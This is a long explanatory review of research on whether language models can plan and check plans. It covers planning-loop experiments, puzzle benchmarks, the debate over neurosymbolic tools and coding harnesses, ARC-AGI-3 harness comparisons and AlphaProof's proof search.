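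In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue that language models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves. Their main evidence comes from Blocksworld, a standard test about stacking blocks. GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 problems without a worked example. It solved 1 of 600 in Mystery Blocksworld, a version that gives the actions and objects misleading names. A conventional planning program does equally well on both versions because it ignores what the names mean. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was probably retrieving plans similar to ones in its training data. If so, there is no reason to expect checking plans to be easier for it than making them, although checking is usually easier for a computer.

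Kambhampati and colleagues also make a theoretical argument, which is weaker. A language model spends a constant amount of time on each token, and they say such a system can't be doing principled reasoning, since some problems take far longer than others. But a model that writes out its reasoning can spend more tokens on a harder problem. They reply in a footnote that this changes the original prompt or the training. That is true, but the argument then applies only to models that answer immediately.

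### The loop on three blocks

Kambhampati and colleagues think language models are good at suggesting plans. They propose a loop, LLM-Modulo, in which a model suggests a plan and outside checkers accept or reject it. Suppose block C sits on block A, and block B stands alone on the table. The goal is to stack A on B and B on C, moving only blocks with nothing on top of them.

1. The model proposes moving C to the table, then A onto B, then B onto C.
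2. The checker follows the plan. The first two moves are legal, but the third is not, because A is now on top of B.
3. A controlling program sends the model the problem again, together with the failed plan and the error.
4. The model proposes moving C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. The checker accepts this plan and the loop ends.

The first plan achieved half of the goal in a way that blocked the other half. Kambhampati and colleagues see this kind of interaction between goals as the hard part of planning. In their view, models contain a lot of knowledge about actions and their effects but can't reliably combine it into a plan that works.

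When VAL, a widely used plan checker, tested the model's plans, the success rate on Blocksworld rose to 82 percent within 15 rounds. On Mystery Blocksworld it reached only about 10 percent, because the model rarely suggested a plausible plan.

*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) applied the loop to everyday scheduling. For a trip through several cities, one checker compared the length of each stay with the request, another looked for the necessary flights, and a third confirmed that the traveller was in the right city for each event. Ten rounds raised GPT-4o's success rate on these trips from 3 to 40 percent, and its rate at finding meeting times from 56 to 83 percent. The researchers used the checking code that came with the tests, but they also asked GPT-4 Turbo to write such checkers. Its versions also worked after minor corrections,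 so a language model can help build the symbolic part too.

### GPT-4 as its own critic

Two things change at once when a checker joins a model: the model gets more attempts, and it gets feedback on them. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, separated the two. They gave GPT-4 100 problems of each of four kinds:

- Game of 24, which asks for an arithmetic expression that combines four given numbers to make 24.
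- Graph colouring, which asks for a colour for each point of a network so that no two connected points match.
- Blocksworld.
- Mystery Blocksworld.

In one arrangement GPT-4 criticised its own answers and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. In another, a sound checker did the criticising. In a third, the checker gave no feedback at all, and the program simply asked GPT-4 the original question up to 15 times until the checker accepted an answer. As a further comparison, they took the most common of 15 answers without using a checker. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

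| | One answer | Self-criticism | Sound checker, names first error | Sound checker, no feedback | Most common of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 | 6 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 | 14 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 | 42 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 4 |

GPT-4 kept most of the checker's benefit even when it wasn't told what was wrong with its answers. On graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, it did at least as well without that feedback. On Blocksworld, however, telling it the first error raised the score from 68 to 87. The extra attempts don't explain the checker's benefit, because fifteen answers without a checker scored about the same as one (last column). On these tests, the gain came from having something that could recognise a right answer.

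Stechly and colleagues describe a performance collapse under self-criticism in most of the domains. The clearest case is graph colouring, where the score fell from 16 to 2. The score fell by only two problems out of 100 on Game of 24 and four on Mystery Blocksworld, and it rose on Blocksworld.

GPT-4's errors as a checker explain the difference. In a separate test, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans. Its overall accuracy on those two tasks was 72 and 80 percent. Most of the test answers were wrong, so a program that rejected everything would have scored 76 and 79 percent. GPT-4 was accurate enough to be of some use on Blocksworld, where it rejected only 15 percent of the correct plans and accepted 19 percent of the wrong ones.

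### Why asking again works, and where it stops

The formula for repeated guessing with a sound checker is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the success rate per attempt and k is the number of attempts. It gives 79 percent after 15 attempts when p = 0.1. GPT-4 did much worse than the formula predicts from its average success rates. On graph colouring, where its average was 16 percent, the formula predicts 93 percent after 15 attempts, but GPT-4 reached 40 percent. On Blocksworld, the formula predicts almost 100 percent, and GPT-4 reached 68 percent.

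The reason is that p differs from problem to problem. Suppose GPT-4 had a 40 percent chance of solving each of 40 graphs and no chance of solving the other 60. Its average for a single answer would be 16 percent, and 15 attempts would solve almost all of the 40. This fits the actual result, where going from 15 to 25 attempts raised the score only from 40 to 44.

So the model limits how much the loop can help. On Gundawar and colleagues' hardest trips, with ten cities each, GPT-4o solved none of 200 without the loop and 6 with it. The smaller GPT-4o mini solved none either way.

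The checker also sets a limit if it sometimes accepts wrong answers. Suppose it accepts every right answer, but accepts a wrong one with probability f. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes. It is right and accepted with probability p, wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f, or rejected, in which case the loop continues. The probability that an accepted answer is right is therefore

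p / (p + (1 − p)f)

At f = 0.05, this is 69 percent if p = 0.1 but only 2 percent if p = 0.001. More attempts make the loop more likely to return an answer, but they don't make that answer more reliable, because the number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect on short programming tasks. They used each task's ordinary tests as the checker and a much larger set of hidden tests to find out which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models had a lower p, and a larger share of their accepted programs was wrong. For some of these models, accepted programs were correct less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, no matter how many times the weaker model was resampled.

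Stroebl and colleagues also considered what happens if a wrong program does harm. Suppose a correct answer gains 1 point and an accepted wrong answer loses c points. If p is the chance that an attempt is correct and f is the chance that the checker accepts a wrong one, an attempt is worth making only if p is greater than (1 − p)fc. With f = 0.05 and p = 0.1, c must be below about 2.2. With p = 0.001, it must be below about 0.02. Since the easy problems leave the loop early, later attempts go increasingly to problems with a low p. The best number of attempts was often below 10, even if computation was free, and was sometimes zero.

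### Reasoning models without a checker

The GPT-4 results are now history. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, whose 2026 revision includes newer models, wrote 360 new problems across eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. These are much harder than the earlier tests. PlanBench, the collection behind the 2024 argument, has Blocksworld problems with at most 5 blocks, while the new set goes up to 477. The models had no tools and received no feedback. VAL only graded their plans afterwards. Corrêa and colleagues also ran every problem with random strings in place of all the names:

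| | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (conventional planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

Scorpion Maidu, a planning program, won its track of the 2023 competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026, solved more problems than Scorpion Maidu when they used ordinary names and nearly as many when the names were random, which contradicts the claim that language models can't plan. The results are also evidence against the retrieval explanation, because random names reduced Gemini's total by seven problems in the four domains it often recognised and by the same number in the other four. Memory may still have helped with the domains that Gemini's written reasoning shows it recognised despite the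 random names.

The planners still have large advantages. On problems with ordinary names, the best planner solved more than Gemini 3.1 Pro in four of the eight domains, including Rovers, where LAMA solved 34 of 45 and Gemini solved 16. The planners ran on a single processor core with a 30-minute limit and often needed only seconds, while the language models used orders of magnitude more energy. A planner with a comparable computing budget might well have solved more than 234 problems. For a problem already written in PDDL, a conventional planner is usually the sensible choice.

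Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's jump over GPT-4.1 probably comes from its training for reasoning, in which automatic checkers may well have supplied some of the rewards.

A second comparison seems to favour the older view for one model but not for another. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used PlanBench itself. In its system, a language model translates the problem into PDDL, uses error messages to repair the translation, and leaves the search to a conventional planner. The planner does much more than the checker in LLM-Modulo. On Mystery Blocksworld, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 33 percent of the problems alone and 100 percent with this system. Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97 percent either way.

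GPT-5.4's low score probably doesn't reflect the limit of what the model can do. Without the planner, the smaller and older GPT-5 mini averaged 77 percent on the four PlanBench tasks, while GPT-5.4 averaged 28. The gap is likely due to how much reasoning each model wrote before answering, which users can set. Whatever the cause, the planner's contribution ranged from two thirds of the problems to none, depending on which current model it was paired with.

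The planner could also make results worse. On difficult instances of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78 percent alone and 20 percent with the planning system, while GPT-5 mini improved from about 13 to 34 percent. A planner can only solve the problem that the model writes down for it, and a model may be better at solving a puzzle than at formalising it.

### Apple's puzzles

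Much of the public argument about planning has concerned *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Apple. They tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on four puzzles whose size they could increase gradually. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves.

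On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached that size, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them an algorithm for solving the puzzle didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models fail to develop a general ability to solve such problems.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiments mostly measured their own design. He had three main objections:

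- The largest Hanoi solutions don't fit in the permitted output. At about 10 tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but not for 13.
- Some problems had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, nobody can solve it.
- Several models could write a short program that solves the 15-disk Hanoi puzzle, which takes 32,767 moves. Lawsen calls this test preliminary.

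The second objection was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases. They also dropped Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the first objection doesn't explain the main result, because accuracy collapsed at around eight disks, where the solution has 255 moves and needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen suggests that the models cut their answers short, but Shojaee and colleagues typically found wrong moves at around move 40 of the 255.

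The third objection is that the models could have written a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi instead of listing the moves. That program is in many textbooks, and a computer running it makes all the moves. Shojaee and colleagues barred tools because they wanted to see whether the models could carry out the steps themselves. Both sides have a point, since the models knew the method but couldn't execute it reliably, and people who only need the solution would let them write the program.

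Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for the Hanoi solution a few moves at a time to rule out output length as the cause of failure. The model still failed at around eight disks. On river crossing, it handled 100 pairs with a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The number of moves was therefore a poor guide to difficulty. The larger boat allows many ways across, while the smaller one allows very few.

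Errors also compound over a long solution, as they did in AlphaGeometry2's whole proofs. A model that gets each move right with probability 0.99 completes all 255 moves about 8 percent of the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports a program that completed the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The program asked the model for one move at a time and showed it only what it needed for that move. It discarded answers with signs of trouble, such as a faulty format, and counted the rest as votes until one answer was k votes ahead of every other.

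If there is only one plausible wrong answer, the right one wins this vote with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, the vote goes wrong about once in 100 million moves, so the whole solution succeeds about 99 percent of the time. With k = 3, it would succeed only about 34 percent of the time. Voting works here without an outside checker because a large majority of the answers for a single Hanoi move are right. It did not help GPT-4 in Stechly and colleagues' tests because right answers were usually a minority.

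Fairly small models without special reasoning training were enough for this. Much of the success was due to the surrounding program, which recorded the votes and passed each position to the next call, and to the people who divided the task into steps beforehand. Because the models were carrying out a known procedure, the result doesn't show that voting would help a model find a plan.

### Models as checkers of plans

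Shojaee and colleagues found evidence against the strongest form of the claim that models can't check their own work. They used a simulator to grade the intermediate solutions in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning. On moderately hard puzzles, the model usually tried wrong solutions first and found the right one later, without any outside signal. On easy puzzles, it often found the right solution early and then wasted effort on wrong ones. On the hardest puzzles, it settled on an early mistake and never recovered.

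Scaling seems to improve a model's ability to check whether a plan works, though the evidence comes from small models. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave eleven open models, none with more than 27 billion parameters, 1,040 questions about eight parts of planning. Two separate abilities explained the results better than a single planning ability did. One covers local steps, such as whether an action is permitted, what it changes and whether a given plan works. It improved with model size and with written reasoning. The other covers which goals are reachable at all and which conditions every successful plan must meet at some point, and it hardly improved with either.

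Huang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to predict whether a proposed answer was valid. The classifier was right 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the models' written judgements. The internal activity evidently contained some information needed for checking that the written judgements didn't reflect.

A model is an unreliable substitute for a program like VAL. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5 mini grade plans by comparing them with reference solutions. When they repeated the grading on only the plans GPT-5.4 had written, the success rate for the same plans varied by an average of 7 percentage points across the seven tasks, and by 12 on one of them.

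How much a checker's mistakes matter depends on how often the planner is right. A checker that accepts 5 percent of wrong plans is nearly useless if only one plan in a thousand is right. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 68 percent of the 360 problems, and at that rate the same checker would make an accepted plan about 98 percent reliable. This calculation assumes that the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the planner's. That is doubtful when one model does both jobs, because the error that produces a bad plan may also lead the model to accept it. VAL works independently of the model, so it doesn't repeat the model's errors, and following a finished plan takes very little computation.

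## o3, Grok 4 and Claude Code: what the tools and the surrounding program add

A commercial AI product joins its language model to many programs, including a Python interpreter, a web search tool, a file editor and the harness that connects them. This makes it harder to tell how much each part contributes than in a geometry prover or a planning loop. Gary Marcus has made two widely read arguments about such products. In July 2025, he argued that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 owed much of their improvement to calling code. In 2026, after the source code of Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code leaked, he argued that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

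### The argument from Grok 4

In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a G7 audience in 2018 that recent progress had come from data, "not from people putting programs inside". In 2023 OpenAI released Code Interpreter, which lets a language model write Python code and have a computer run it. Marcus points out that this does put a program inside, and that OpenAI's engineers built the connection by hand. He adds that reasoning models borrow search and repeated attempts from symbolic AI, and he suspects that their developers also train them on data generated by symbolic rules.

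Marcus's main evidence is a chart from the launch of Grok 4 showing scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from many academic fields. The scores without tools level off as computing power increases, while the scores with tools are far higher. He concludes that pure scaling has reached diminishing returns and that many recent gains probably come from better use of symbolic tools. He admits that the units on the horizontal axis are unclear. He also says that o3 hallucinates more than its predecessor o1.

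One of his smaller examples shows more clearly what an interpreter contributes. ChatGPT, apparently working without one, filled a five-by-five crossword grid with START, TRACE, ACORN, REACT and TENTS. It reported that the fourth column spells REACT, but that column spells RCRCT. With an interpreter, o3 produced TRASH, REPAY, APPLE, SALON and HYENA, which read the same across and down.

A call to the interpreter goes like this:

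1. The harness sends the model the request and a description of the available tools.
2. The model writes a Python program, marks it as code to run, and stops.
3. The harness copies the code into a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the computer, and starts the interpreter.
4. The interpreter runs the code exactly as written and prints a result or an error message.
5. The harness adds this output to the conversation. The model then answers or writes another program.

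For the word square, the program could search a dictionary row by row. If the first word is TRASH, the second has to begin with R. If the second is REPAY, the third has to begin with AP, so APPLE fits. The fourth then has to begin with SAL, and if it is SALON, the fifth has to begin with HYEN. Whenever no word fits, the program goes back a row and tries the next candidate.

The interpreter is reasoning here, since it rejects thousands of grids and finds one that meets every constraint. Marcus is right that this work happens outside the network. But the model had to recognise the puzzle as a search problem and write a correct program for it, which is reasoning too. The harness only moved text back and forth. The example also compares two different models, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the interpreter.

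### Scores with and without tools

Developers have since published the same kind of comparison for newer models. R&D World (2026) collected results on Humanity's Last Exam from Anthropic's system cards and OpenAI's launch materials. The last column divides the gain from tools by the share of questions the model got wrong without them:

| | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed (%) |
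|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 | 18 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 5.5 | 13 |

The scores without tools did not level off. There's AI For That's *Humanity's Last Exam* lists a score of 44.4 percent for Grok 4 Heavy, the strongest version at the July 2025 launch. Eleven months later, Mythos 5 scored almost 15 points more without tools. The flattening Marcus saw in the chart was therefore not a limit on what a network can do alone. His point about scaling could still hold in a narrower form, since symbolic checkers may have helped in training.

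Tools and better models contribute similar amounts here. Switching from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 without tools adds 9.2 points, while giving Opus 4.8 tools adds 8.1. The gain from tools is smaller for stronger models, mainly because they make fewer errors for tools to correct. As a share of those errors, the gain falls much less.

Only the scores with tools have recently stopped rising. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 both score about 65 percent with tools, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 65.0 for the later Claude Fable 5.1. The GPT-6 Astra model scores 57.2 with tools, less than Mythos 5 scores without them. Scores with tools may have stopped rising because some of the remaining questions are ambiguous or have wrong reference answers, which neither tools nor scaling would fix.

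These gains are also a poor measure of what code contributes. In Anthropic's test of Mythos Preview, "with tools" meant web search, fetching web pages, running code, and summarising the conversation every 50,000 tokens up to a total of 3 million, according to hugobowne in *Humanity's Last Exam*. Looking things up helps on an exam about specialised knowledge. The model may also use much more computation when it has tools, which could account for part of the gain.

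On other tasks, adding tools improves scores far more than switching to a new model. GDP.pdf tests models with 100 prompts about real-world PDF documents. Under strict grading, Claude Fable 5 scored 29.8 percent, against 24.9 percent for GPT-5.5, the previous leader. Zvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the score rose to 72.7 percent with an internal harness and to 87.6 percent with Python tools. Taken alone, this test would support Marcus's view of tools.

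### The leaked code

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, which writes and edits software on a user's computer. The company had included an internal debugging file in a routine update (Axios, *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, 2026).

In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus argues that Claude Code is that advance and that its leaked source code proves it is not a pure language model. He describes a file called print.ts as its "kernel", with 3,167 lines, 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He considers this classical symbolic AI, a large set of if-then rules inside a deterministic loop. Anthropic had excellent networks and every reason to use them instead, so he infers that it wrote these rules because a language model is too erratic when a pattern has to be right. Marcus concludes that adding some symbolic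 AI can achieve much more than scaling alone, and that this should greatly affect where investors put their money.

Evidence from other products supports the point about Anthropic's choices. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral. They find relevant code by searching for exact text, matching file names or parsing the code's grammar, and none uses a neural representation of code for this. The paper also compares April and July 2026 versions of eight harnesses, and finds that developers were moving rules about the agent's behaviour out of the written prompt and into configuration settings. One would expect this if a prompt alone does not make a model follow rules reliably.

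But print.ts is weak evidence for Marcus's conclusion. *Claude Code Source Leak* (Vaughan, 2026) gives the 486 as its cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a piece of code. Each "if" and each loop adds one. A high count means that the code is hard to test, but it doesn't measure whether the branches solve the user's problem, and even a payroll program can have thousands of them.

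TechTrenches' *The Snake That Ate Itself* reports what one programmer found in the 3,167 lines, which form a single function. The function runs the agent, but also handles keyboard interruptions, usage limits, logging in to Amazon's cloud service, loading plugins and switching models. The programmer said it should be eight to ten separate modules. Marcus also calls the symbolic code "a mess" in a footnote. The leak did contain some literal pattern matching elsewhere, in a rule that searches users' messages for words such as "horrible" and "awful" to detect frustration.

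The centre of the program seems to be query.ts rather than print.ts. *Claude Code Exposed* (bits-bytes-nn, 2026) locates the main loop in query.ts, which has 1,729 lines. *Inside Claude Code's Source Code* (0xlumos) agrees, and says that every session runs through that loop, whether or not the user is in the interactive interface.

### Who decides what in a coding harness

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to repair a function that gives the wrong date in leap years. The harness and the network divide the work roughly as follows:

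| Step | Ordinary code | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble the context | Collects the conversation and the project's recent changes | |
| Choose an action | Supplies a list of tools | Decides to open the date function, and later how to change it |
| Check permission | Applies fixed rules to risky commands | In automatic mode, judges whether the action fits the request |
| Carry it out | Edits the file, runs the tests and returns the output | |
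| Make room | Starts a summary when the context is nearly full | Writes the summary |
| Handle a failure | Enforces limits on repeated failures | Reads the error and tries another repair |

The permission system is the part of Claude Code that looks most like a rule-based AI system. Its checks on shell commands, the typed instructions that can delete files or change settings, take up 2,592 lines, according to Crosley. In automatic mode, though, a second neural model checks whether each tool call matches what the user wanted. Ordinary code then makes the agent stop and wait for a person after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in total.

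The model and the surrounding program also share the work of making room for new text. The model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, 200,000 in the versions of Claude that *SWE-Milestone* (2026) tested. At about 80 percent of that limit, Claude Code starts compaction, which replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. According to Khare, the model writes the summary under set headings, including a record of everything the user said, and a short routine removes the model's preparatory notes.

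Errors in this control code can be expensive. A comment in the leaked source recorded 1,279 sessions in which compaction had failed more than 50 times in a row, wasting about 250,000 model calls a day. TechTrenches says the fix was three lines of code that stop compaction after a set number of failures. This saves a lot of money but doesn't improve the model's reasoning on problems such as leap years.

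Most of the harness's own code is control code of this kind. Symbolic programs contribute to the reasoning mainly through the tools that the harness calls. A compiler can find an inconsistency that the model missed, and a failed test can show that a repair doesn't work. Those tools are better evidence for the value of symbolic AI in Claude Code than print.ts is.

### A harness of 100 lines

Mini-SWE-agent, a research program of about 100 lines, comes close to testing whether elaborate rules make coding agents capable. If they do, a harness without them should do much worse. The program runs a simple loop in which the model writes a shell command, the computer executes it, and the program adds the output to the conversation. The shell is its only tool. It limits cost and the number of steps, but it doesn't compact the conversation or use a second agent.

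Barbaste and colleagues report that its results on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents repair real faults in public software projects, are in the same range as those of systems about a thousand times larger. The comparison is loose because the results come from different models and dates, but their similarity would be hard to explain if the larger systems' performance came mostly from thousands of hand-written branches. Barbaste and colleagues conclude that the large harnesses mainly add safety, recovery from errors, cost control and room for extensions.

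Harness design can still affect the score. Barbaste and colleagues also describe a system by Lin and others that starts with a similar shell-only harness and improves it automatically, using records of earlier runs. It reached 71.9 percent on the same test, and the improved harness also helped models from other families. In ablations, the gain came from better tools, long-term memory and the code between the model and its tools. Changing only the prompt's instructions didn't help.

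Models' scores on coding tests often differ by more than a harness could easily explain. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where an agent completes tasks by typing commands, OpenAI reports 57.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra, 37.3 for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 19.1 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Every agent on this test needs a harness, so having one can't explain the gaps, though some harnesses may suit their models better than others.

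Whether Marcus is right that Claude Code is "better" because of its symbolic part therefore depends on what it is compared with. It is certainly better than the same model in a chat window that can't open a file or run a test, and that difference comes from the harness. But much of Claude Code's improvement since early 2025 seems to come from the model. A member of the Claude Code team told the programmer Simon Willison that she had to watch every small thing the first version, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, tried to do. The harness also changed over that period, so we can't tell from her recollection how much of the improvement came from the model.

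### Two models in two harnesses

The cleanest published swap involves games instead of code. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions. A player must work out the rules and goal by trial and error, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

The foundation that runs the test, ARC Prize, uses a deliberately simple standard harness. It gives the model no code interpreter. It also discards the model's private reasoning after each action, keeping only brief notes, and drops the oldest part of the record when the conversation gets long. GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly under these conditions. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its developers explain that the model had to work out the game afresh at every move. They kept its reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, as in OpenAI's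 own products. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* later reported a similar comparison for the newer model:

| | Standard harness (%) | Reasoning kept, with compaction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra (semi-private games) | 62.7 | 99.9 |

If the harness changes first, it adds 25.0 points and the new model then adds 61.6. If the model changes first, it adds 49.4 points and the harness then adds 37.2. The model contributes more in either order, averaging about 64 percent of the total gain. The two rows use different games, which probably understates the model's share, because Sol scored only 7.8 percent on the semi-private games in the standard harness.

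News coverage often missed this distinction. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes reports, including TNW's own, for comparing Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. It adds that Astra scored 96.7 percent in OpenAI's harness with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result in the standard harness. The effect is striking, but the headline overstates it. Sol reached only 38.3 percent with the same harness and effort setting, so the harness alone cannot explain Astra's score.

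The standard harness also allows a comparison in which only the model changes. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 later scored 30.2 percent, and Astra scored 62.7 percent. All four models date from 2026.

Even the harness's share of Astra's gain is not evidence for symbolic reasoning. The two settings let the network read what it wrote earlier, and they contain no solver or rules about puzzles. A program that stores these notes is useful, and by a broad definition it is symbolic, but the ideas in the notes come from the network.

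A richer harness can do more for a weaker model. Strands Agents, which develops harnesses, ran Opus 5 in its own and reached 99.95 percent, about 70 points more than in the standard one. The change of harness raised Opus 5's score more than all the progress since Opus 4.7 had. Running Opus 4.7 in the same harness would show how much of the gain depends on a capable model.

ARC Prize's most interesting observation for Marcus's case is that Astra built separate tools for each game in another setup, where it could write and run code. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols, then checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. This is close to the explicit world model that Marcus says AI needs, but a neural network wrote it. Astra also did something similar without an interpreter, inventing a compact symbolic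 notation for objects, positions and planned moves. No program executed that notation, so the network alone worked out what followed from it.

### What Marcus counts as vindication

Marcus (2026) sees AI companies' use of harnesses and neurosymbolic tools as "absolute vindication" of his long-held view that such tools must be part of the solution, and he said people would soon forget that they had ever argued against it. He was replying in May 2026 to someone who asked why he treats the use of these tools as a failure by the companies, which he denied doing.

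He has a strong case on the history, since Hinton did ridicule hybrids and companies now sell them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) also supports him on the value of combining methods. It identifies the year's defining theme as the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly revises a program for one task in response to feedback. Some of these loops used commercial language models.

In the online discussion *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, one commenter objected that if giving a model Python counts as a win for Marcus, then the large AI companies have been winning since 2022, and his claim "looks like a surrender". Another replied that the essay's point was that leaders in the field had dismissed the need for such tools. Both comments are fair, since hybrids may have deserved more respect even if scaling helped make Claude Code better.

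A harder objection for Marcus is that a weak model in a good harness still does badly. He partly anticipated this in 2025, when he wrote that the system writing the code still depends heavily on similarity to its training examples, so the code can be wrong when a problem is unfamiliar. That explains why an interpreter isn't enough, but it also means that the network's quality limits the hybrid's, which is what a supporter of scaling would say. The code in print.ts doesn't show that Anthropic could have got the same results with an older model.

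### Learning to use the tools

Tools sometimes become unnecessary as models improve. Earlier Claude models struggled with the video game Pokémon FireRed even when a harness gave them extra tools, but Fable 5 finished it using only images of the screen, according to Anthropic. Better models can also benefit more from a tool. In the card game Slay the Spire, access to files for keeping notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's.

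That skill comes at least partly from training. OpenAI says it trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning and to summaries of long conversations, so ARC Prize's standard harness removed something the models had learned to rely on. *SWE-Milestone* describes the models in OpenAI's coding assistant Codex as trained to continue from their own summaries. Reinforcement learning can similarly teach a model when to call a tool.

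Marcus himself wrote in 2025 that the field was probably stuck on getting models to "understand" which tool to use and when. If further training solves that problem, scores with tools will rise while scores without them may hardly change. Comparing the two would then make the whole improvement seem to come from the tools, even though only the network had changed.

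## The Mathematical Olympiad: proofs in Lean against proofs in prose

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems worth seven points each, and contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2024, Google DeepMind's program AlphaProof wrote olympiad proofs in Lean, which checked every step. In 2025, the company's next contest system, a version of its general model Gemini, wrote proofs in ordinary language without Lean and scored higher. Comparing the two systems' results comes close to an ablation of the proof checker.

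### How AlphaProof searches

People who write Lean proofs mostly type tactics, short commands that each change what remains to be proved. AlphaProof does the same (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, 2025). For example, one can use tactics to prove Euclid's theorem that for every whole number n there is a prime greater than n.

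1. Lean displays the goal, which is to find a prime p greater than n.
2. A neural network reads the goal and proposes several tactics. One defines p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.
3. Lean runs each tactic, rejects those that fail and displays the new goals for the others. Here there are two: p is prime, and p is greater than n.
4. The network proposes tactics for these goals. For the second, suppose p is at most n. Then p divides n! as well as n! + 1, so it divides 1, which is impossible.
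5. When no goals remain, Lean's kernel checks the whole proof.

Lean accepts any legal step, however useless, so it keeps errors out of the proof but doesn't indicate where to go next. That guidance comes from the network, which has 3 billion parameters. It gives a probability for each tactic and an estimate of how many more tactics the proof needs. A tree search, adapted from DeepMind's chess and Go program AlphaZero, combines the two. Apart from a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities, it picks the tactic a with the highest value of

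Q(a) + c · π(a) · √N / (n(a) + 1)

Q(a) is close to 1 when few steps seem to remain, and π(a) is the network's probability for the tactic. N counts all the tries from this state, n(a) counts the tries of this tactic, and c is a weight. If c is 1 and N is 100, a tactic with probability 0.6 that the search has tried 59 times gets 0.1 from the second term. An untried tactic with probability 0.1 gets 1. The search therefore tries the second tactic next, unless the first seems much closer to a proof.

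### Training on translated problems and on variants

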